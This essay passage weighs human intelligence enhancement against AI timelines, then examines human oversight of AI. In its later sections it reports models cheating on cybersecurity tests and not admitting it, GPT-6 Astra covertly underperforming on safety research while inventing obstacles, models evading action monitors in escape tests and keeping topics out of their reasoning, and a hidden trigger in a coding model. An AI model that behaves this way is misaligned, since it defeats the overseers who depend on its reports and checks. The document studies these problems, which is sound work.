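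His argument about ideas is better. Causing harm takes less understanding than preventing it, just as injuring a patient takes less knowledge than operating on one. Thinking matters even more for problems that allow only one attempt, because nobody can learn from failures. Benson-Tilsen also expects that a world with many more brilliant scientists would have less reason to take risks with AI, since people could cure diseases without it. AI developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were clearly smarter and better informed than they were.

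In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists reasons to think the opposite, not all of which he believes. One is that theoretical research into new kinds of AI depends more on difficult ideas than large training runs do, so cleverer people would speed it up more. Such research also needs only ordinary computers, which makes it hard to regulate, whereas inspectors can detect a large data centre by its use of power and chips. Another is that laws and treaties depend more on persuading people, which extra intelligence might speed up less.

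This is a serious problem for the plan to halt AI first, because inspectors could enforce a halt on data centres but could not see the research that the enhanced people would be especially good at. Benson-Tilsen argues that good outcomes need more ideas, but this does not show that safety work would speed up more than AI development.

One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145 but almost none of them work on the dangers of AI, and concluded that strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Someone replied that good judgement needs both intelligence and other, rarer traits, so intelligence still helps people who have those traits. Another reader worried that developers of enhancement would aim at IQ because they can measure it and have no comparable test of wisdom, and so would produce people who were more capable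 but no wiser.

Despite these doubts, the field has begun to attract some funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a 2026 grant round for what it calls human self-enhancement and empowerment, with an estimated $2 million to $4 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The round invited technical research as well as philosophical work on how people should use the results. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November. Benson-Tilsen was among those choosing which projects to recommend. The organisers describe enhancement as a way for humans to "keep pace with AI", a hope that Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

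A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that strong genetic enhancement might be technically possible in 5 to 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion. The whole round would cover at most 2 per cent of even the lower figure.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy embryo selection. A fertility clinic creates several embryos, and a company reads their DNA and gives each a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. The average benefit is easy to calculate:

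*expected gain = expected maximum of n standard normal draws × spread of the predictor among siblings*

A standard normal draw is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten draws averages 1.54. The spread is the standard deviation of the siblings' predicted IQs, which depends on how good the predictor is.

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, an American company, launched a predictor that it had tested on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, after an adjustment for the unreliability of the test. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, and siblings have about half the population's variance, so:

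*spread among siblings = 15 × √0.19 × √0.5 ≈ 4.6 IQ points*

*gain from ten embryos = 1.54 × 4.6 ≈ 7 IQ points*

Selecting from five embryos gains about 5 IQ points. Nucleus advertised 14 points, which is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the test would not deliberately choose the lowest, so the company's white paper gives the gain over an average embryo as 7 points.

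A sceptical essay from before the launch, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, put the maximum gain from ten embryos at about 6 points. The two figures are closer than they look, because the essay used an upper limit of 14 per cent for the variance a predictor could explain and did not adjust for the test's unreliability. The adjustment is reasonable here, since genes affect a child's ability and not their luck on a short test. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated a gain of only 3 points from ten embryos, so predictors have improved a good deal.

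They have less room to improve further. Nucleus says its score captures 62 per cent of the effect of common genetic variants. If so, a perfect score of the same kind would raise the gain from 7 points to 7/√0.62, or about 9. Larger batches of embryos bring diminishing returns. With today's predictor, choosing the best of 1,000 would add about 15 points, only about twice as much as choosing the best of ten. According to the essay, even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for one couple.

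The gain is also an average, and a particular child may turn out quite differently. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the selected child would score higher than a randomly chosen sibling about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without selection. The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Freedom Bunker reports that the company said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's committees advised against any clinical use of polygenic screening for now.

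Seven IQ points would do little for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. Among 1,000 children of average parents, one or two would normally have an IQ above 145. If each child were selected from ten embryos, four or five would. These would be useful extra scientists, but not a step beyond Einstein.

Advocates of stronger methods therefore want to repeat the selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. Scientists would turn cells from the chosen embryos into new eggs and sperm, use those to make new embryos, and choose again. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add up to 65 IQ points, though they assumed a much better predictor than today's. Nobody can yet repeat selection this way with human cells. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that one company, Conception, is still trying to make human eggs from blood cells.

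### Editing genes

Gene editing could in principle go further than selection, because it would not depend on which variants the parents carry. Scientists can already change single genes in embryos. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, a group led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported in June 2026 that it had corrected harmful variants of two genes with base editing, which swaps one letter of DNA for another without cutting both strands. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) describes Columbia research that found such techniques accurate but with risks that rule out their use in clinics for now.

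Raising intelligence would take far more than two edits, and scientists do not know which ones to make. A polygenic score can use a variant that merely tends to be inherited along with the causal one, but an editor has to change the causal variant itself. *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules* explains that breeders face the same problem in livestock, where confirming a single causal variant takes years. Most variants probably affect several traits, so an edit that raised intelligence might also cause illness.

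The number of edits makes every error more serious. Suppose each correct edit added 0.2 IQ points and carried a 1 per cent chance of serious harm. A gain of 30 points would take 150 edits, and the chance of avoiding harm altogether would be:

*0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22*

If only half the chosen variants turned out to matter, the embryo would need 300 edits and the chance would fall to 5 per cent. Technicians would therefore need much greater precision than a single edit requires.

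*Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that dozens or hundreds of edits may become possible over the coming decades. The paper models disease, which is an easier target than intelligence because a few rare variants have large protective effects. Even Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, expects editing many genes at once to be "quite a few years away" (SynBioBeta, *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*).

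Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But nobody has a good way of delivering the edits to enough brain cells, and some of the relevant genes may have most of their effect in childhood.

### Connecting brains to computers

Brain-computer interfaces have restored communication to people who had lost it, though not yet at the speed of ordinary speech. In 2023 two research groups used implants to turn the brain activity of people who could no longer speak into text, at 62 and 78 words a minute. Both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong when they used a large vocabulary. English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, because readers can guess much of what comes next, and a word has about five letters. That gives a rough conversion:

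*bits per second = words per minute × 5 / 60*

The two systems therefore transmitted about 5 and 6.5 bits per second, before allowing for errors. Ordinary conversation, at about 160 words a minute, carries about 13. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits per second, close to what its engineers managed with a mouse.

A faster connection may not help much, because the brain seems to be the bottleneck. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimated that human thought runs at about 10 bits per second, with similar figures for typing, speaking, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses take in around a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister predict that an implant would let Musk communicate at about 10 bits per second, which is no faster than he could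 by telephone.

Other neuroscientists object that this figure leaves out much of the brain's work, such as controlling the body's movements. That is a fair criticism of the figure as a measure of the whole brain, but it matters less here because deliberate thought is what limits someone trying to understand an AI system.

Getting information into the brain is no easier to improve. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a screen already delivers text to the brain through a visual system that absorbs it very well. To improve on reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores either. If they found out, AI developers might be the first to use the discovery.

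An implant could instead add connections within the brain so that distant regions work together better. This would avoid the limits of screens and keyboards, but it remains speculative.

### Drugs and education

Stimulants are available today, but they do very little for healthy adults. A 2020 meta-analysis by Carl Roberts and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.21 standard deviations on cognitive tests for methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.12 for modafinil, and no significant improvement for amphetamine. On an IQ scale, these gains would be about 3 and 2 points, and would last only as long as the drug's effects. The tests mostly measured abilities such as memory and attention. When Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people harder problems in 2023, stimulants made them put in more effort but work less effectively.

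Education has a larger and more lasting effect. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. Their evidence included changes in the school-leaving age, which affected whole year groups regardless of ability, so the tendency of brighter pupils to stay in school longer probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But AI researchers have usually spent about 20 years in education already, and there is little reason to think that another five would raise their IQs by 5 to 25 points. Some of the gain may also be in particular skills that the tests measure, not in general ability.

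### Objections to enhancing children

The main objection to editing embryos is safety, since a mistake could affect the child and all their descendants. Selection does not alter anyone's DNA, but it can still have unintended effects. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites studies in which genetic variants linked to higher scores in children seemed to have the opposite effect when their parents carried them. The essay treats this finding as a sign that nobody fully understands what the scores measure, rather than as evidence that the effect really reverses.

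Future children cannot consent to edits they would inherit, as *Gene Therapy for Cardiovascular Disease* notes, and they cannot consent to selection either. Defenders of selection reply that no child consents to its genes, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents should choose the child who can expect the best life. The reply about consent works better for selection than for editing, because a person would be responsible for harm caused by an edit. It is weaker still if the purpose is to produce alignment researchers, since the child might want a different career.

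Cost is another concern. A full cycle of embryo sequencing and selection typically costs $50,000 to $200,000, according to City News Service. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement should be open to everyone once the expensive early stages are over. But even a free test would help some families much more than others. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that polygenic scores work poorly for people whose ancestry is missing from the training data, which comes mostly from Europeans.

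Finally, embryo selection recalls the history of eugenics. During the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, often after officials had labelled them feeble-minded. According to *Nucleus Genomics*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer has called Nucleus a "new eugenics" company, while its founder, Kian Sadeghi, replies that it only gives parents information. Parents who choose an embryo differ from a state that sterilises people, but their choices can add up to social pressure. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey in which 61 per cent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. If most parents did the same, others might blame those who refused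 for a child who struggled at school.

### How long a child takes to grow up

If parents selected an embryo at the end of 2026, the child would be born in 2027 and, after school, university and a doctorate, would start independent research at 27, in 2054. If stronger genetic methods took 5 to 10 years to develop, the first researchers to benefit from them would start between about 2059 and 2064. One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed that large gains would take about 50 years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before trying anything more ambitious.

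Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Even if that AI arrived 25 years later than forecast, it would still come two years before the child was ready.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can be so confident that advanced AI will arrive soon. He has a point, because enhancement could matter if AI takes much longer than expected, and keeping the option open would cost only a few million dollars. The case for doing this work now is weaker for anyone who accepts the short forecasts, unless they also expect a halt in AI development.

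If a strong enhancement method took 5 years to develop, a child took 28 years from conception to independent research, and the research took 10, governments would have to hold back AI for 43 years. Benson-Tilsen himself counts persuading almost everyone not to build such AI for a century among the problems that nobody knows how to solve. Researchers of ordinary intelligence would also have those 43 years to work on alignment, so enhanced children would make the difference only if the earlier researchers had failed.

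## Can human understanding keep up as AI systems improve?

People already cannot follow everything that AI systems do, and the gap will probably widen unless development slows or checking becomes much faster. They can still keep up on particular questions, such as whether a proof is valid, when they have a reliable way to check the answer. Experts disagree about how serious the gap will become. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two views from a workshop. Some observers expect automated AI research to leave people less able to understand and control AI, while others see it as a mundane extension of what came before. The outcome depends largely on how quickly people can check AI's work, how much of that work they can see, and how accurate an explanation can be while staying short enough to use.

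### When checking takes most of the time

The limit on how much co-improvement can speed up research is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If people's fifth of a project takes as long as before, the whole can never go more than five times faster. The same rule shows how checking comes to dominate the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people spend 20 of them checking. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, and checking takes up 71 per cent of them. In general, if checking takes a share *s* of the original project and everything else becomes *k* times faster:

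*share of time spent checking = s / (s + (1 − s)/k)*

Doubling the AI's speed again would cut the project from 28 days to 24, while halving the checking time would cut it to 18. A manager in a hurry will therefore be tempted to cut the checking, even if no one has found a better way to do it.

Software companies have run into this limit. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University compared more than 700 companies before and after they adopted AI agents that write code. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the companies produced 30 per cent more code, but changes took 49 per cent longer to get from submission into the product. The share of changes that reviewers sent back nearly doubled, and the share of employees doing reviews rose by 14 per cent. The rate at which companies finished tasks and features did not change significantly.

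According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Chen and Stratton think better AI code would need less review, though their data did not yet show this. The data end in March 2026, and coding agents have improved since, so the delay may have shrunk.

In science, the bottleneck is also moving towards testing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that 44 per cent of these scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, and 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

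A scientist who saves seven hours and spends two of them checking still gains five. The figures are the scientists' own estimates, and Google co-led the study. Nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, so a backlog of hypotheses may reflect a shortage of laboratory time more than of understanding.

The companies that build AI are the most important case because people need to understand their systems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. By then AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to correct about 88 per cent of changes, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

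AI agents handled the remaining changes alone, though people checked these too before release. That share rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. It will reach about a quarter by December 2027 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or nearly half if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Two measurements cannot show which is more likely, but in either case the 88 per cent of changes that needed people in September would shrink. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

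OpenAI's researchers have less time to review each piece of AI work. Inc. Russia (2026) describes a letter to the British prime minister from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. It reports that the average OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of AI work each day, up from about half of one eight-hour day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only reviewing could then have given about two hours to each hour of AI work, and would now have about ten minutes.

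Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes one employee as saying that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this overstates the gain in productivity.

The example assumed that checking stays slow, which Amdahl's law does not require, and augmentation is an attempt to speed it up. But for checking to stay at 20 per cent of the project's time, it would have to speed up as much as everything else. A tool that made people twice as fast at checking would be a large achievement by the standards of the experiments so far, but checking would still take 56 per cent of the time if the AI did the rest of the work ten times faster.

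### Reasoning that no longer appears in text

People could check faster if they could easily see what an AI was doing. For the past few years, many models have written out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives people an unusually convenient way to do this. A person can read the reasoning, or have another AI read it and flag problems. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

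AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. One is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI tested this by giving models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will therefore miss more of its thinking.

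Recent models are also better at keeping a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests where researchers told models to leave a restricted environment, recent models avoided detection more often than earlier ones when a monitor checked only their actions. The monitor still detected nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated steps. These tests measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI gave no figures for how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

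AISI had forecast this decline in May in *Loss of Oversight*, based partly on 25 interviews with experts. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

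The written reasoning was never a complete record. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). So people are losing a source that they should not have trusted fully. It was still valuable, because reading a paragraph is far easier than interpreting activations. The tools that interpret activations also did not help predict natural faults in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues.

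Part of the loss of readable reasoning is a commercial choice. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's researchers studied its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that model design, training methods and the wish to save on computing all contributed. A smaller model that reasons at length in writing can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor but costs more to run. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, warns that a company willing to give up readable reasoning gains an advantage over its rivals. Better models can stay readable, but this costs money, and a company that pays for it may lose customers to competitors that do not.

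### Can a short explanation be true?

Even if people could see everything inside a model, they could not take it all in. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored as 16 binary digits (bits), contains about 1.1 trillion bits. A page of English has perhaps 3,000 letters and carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 300-page book holds about 900,000 bits. Recording the weights would take more than a million such books. There are far more possible models than possible pages, so any one-page description must fit a vast number of different models and leave out whatever distinguishes them.

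This argument shows that a short explanation leaves something out, but not that it leaves out anything important. Many settings of the weights produce almost the same behaviour, so there are fewer than 1.1 trillion bits to explain.

A useful explanation has to be short, but a person also has to be able to reason with it. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so the rules of chess, the training program and a record of the program's random choices together determine its weights. That description is short enough to study, but a grandmaster could not use it to work out AlphaZero's next move without running the program.

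The usual reply is that an explanation only needs to include what matters for the question someone is asking. An engineer who wants to know whether a gas tank will burst needs the temperature and pressure, not the positions of the molecules. The same can be true of a model. Suppose a bank wants to know which of 1,000 applicants its lending model will reject, and a simple rule about debt gives the right answer for 970 of them. Listing the 30 exceptions completes the explanation. Identifying one applicant in 1,000 takes about ten bits, so the list takes about 300 bits, or a tenth of a page. A person can therefore understand everything that matters for this question, even though the model may have billions of weights.

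The reply works only if people know which question to ask. The summary "it writes secure code" would have left out the most important fact about the coding model, its hidden 2024 trigger. Safety questions are also often about exceptions. Whether a model will ever help an attacker depends on every possible conversation, and nobody can list the exceptions before finding them.

A more capable system is not always harder to understand. A calculator that never makes a mistake is easier to predict than one that makes occasional strange mistakes. People can predict that AlphaZero will probably beat a grandmaster, even though they can't predict its individual moves, because they know its training rewarded winning, which is easy to define in chess. A language model's aims are often what an investigator is trying to find out. If researchers could establish those aims reliably, they could predict a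 good deal about the model without following its reasoning, so this seems a more promising goal than a full account of how the model works.

### Checking results without understanding them

Mathematicians have already accepted AI-made proofs that almost nobody understands, after software checked every step. They still have to trust the software and make sure the formal statement being proved means what they think it means. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so people can study it carefully. A computer does most of the checking, so this approach largely avoids the limit of human speed. It also doesn't require anyone to see or understand how the AI found the proof.

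This approach works only when someone can state precisely what counts as success. There is no such precise criterion for "this model is safe to release." People can substitute something measurable, but the AI may then do well on the measure without doing what they wanted.

Anthropic's experience with automated safety research illustrates the problem. Its researchers gave AI agents the question of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They measured success by how much of a gap the agents closed, where the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is that of the strong model after training on correct answers:

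*share of the gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which made the agents' success easy to verify. But the result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic deploys. The near-perfect test score therefore did not show whether the method would work elsewhere, and someone had to understand enough to try it there.

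Models also sometimes pass a check by cheating. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each and found that all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. When asked, they admitted it less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that better training could reduce cheating. But AISI warns that success by cheating is especially dangerous in areas where results are hard to verify, such as AI safety research.

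Open-ended research is harder to check than proofs or cybersecurity exercises. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both attempts. Judging the results required understanding, which the researchers had gained by spending months on the same questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the researchers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach.

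### Letting AI interpret AI

If people cannot read everything, another AI can read it for them, as already happens at some companies. Anthropic estimated that if its automated reviewer had examined every change to its code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so the AI would have been a valuable extra reviewer. The estimate does not show that the AI could replace the engineers, because Anthropic did not count the bugs that people catch and the AI would miss.

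People who rely on an AI interpreter have to trust that it is competent, reports honestly, and does not share the blind spots of the system it is examining. Earlier work on panels of AI judges gives reason to think it may share them. Giving the interpreter more information does not always help. In one AISI simulation, an AI monitor missed more violations when it could read the other model's written reasoning as well as its actions.

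The interpreter may also do worse at this work than at other work. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on the safety tasks and 16 per cent on the others, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's staff had first noticed the model giving up on working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of those sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it.

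One OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence of a strategy, and that the model may just have found the tasks dubious but not wanted to refuse them. Even if that is right, the result is troubling for anyone who plans to delegate the work of understanding AI to AI systems. That work is itself safety research, and a model that does it lazily or reluctantly can be as misleading as one that deceives. AISI warns in its letter that an error missed in one model may also affect the next, because developers use current models to build their successors.

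People can check the interpreter by sampling its work. Finding no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen reports would suggest an error rate below about 1 per cent. The same sample size is enough whether the AI wrote ten thousand reports or ten million, so people do not have to check more reports as the AI writes more. But they do have to recognise the mistakes, and in the tests of joint judgement people were right where the AI was wrong in only a small share of cases. A sample is also unlikely to include a rare, serious error.

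Identifying faults in an AI's work may not be enough to get them fixed. The research agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts, but the agents only added caveats to their papers and continued in the same direction. An AI may therefore be able to tell people what is wrong with another AI's work before it can be trusted to fix it, which leaves people with a smaller but still necessary job.

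### Slowing development down

The remaining option is to give people more time. Suppose researchers need 18 months to study each new generation of models properly, and developers release one every six months. After three years, developers will have released six generations and researchers will have studied two. To stop the backlog growing, developers could release a generation every 18 months, or tools could make the researchers three times as fast. If developers released one every 12 months, tools that made researchers 1.5 times as fast would be enough. Better tools therefore reduce how much developers would need to slow down.

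Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, thinks developers should probably slow down now. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), lectures he published with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he argues for time to build the security, governance and risk management that would let developers slow down more sharply later, when it matters most. He also explains why shutting AI down would be harder than it sounds.

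A slowdown requires companies and governments to trust that their rivals are slowing down too. According to AISI's letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and outsiders often cannot check whether developers follow their own safety rules. A company could delay its releases while continuing development just as fast in private. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published a measure of how well its base models predict text and suggested that it could help people pace development. A shared measure would help, but outsiders would still need enough access to confirm the figures and check that a company had not left out its best model.

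AISI says that shortages of computing power and training data may also slow progress, as may AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. It admits that it does not know when or how much AI development will speed up, and that many of its figures come from AI developers. If forecasts that AI will soon replace the best researchers are right, a deliberate slowdown is more urgent, but governments also have less time to arrange one.

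Extra time helps only if people spend it on understanding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time its staff recorded working on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. It grew faster after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. More hours do not guarantee more understanding, but they are one of the few things a company can increase immediately and without its rivals' agreement.
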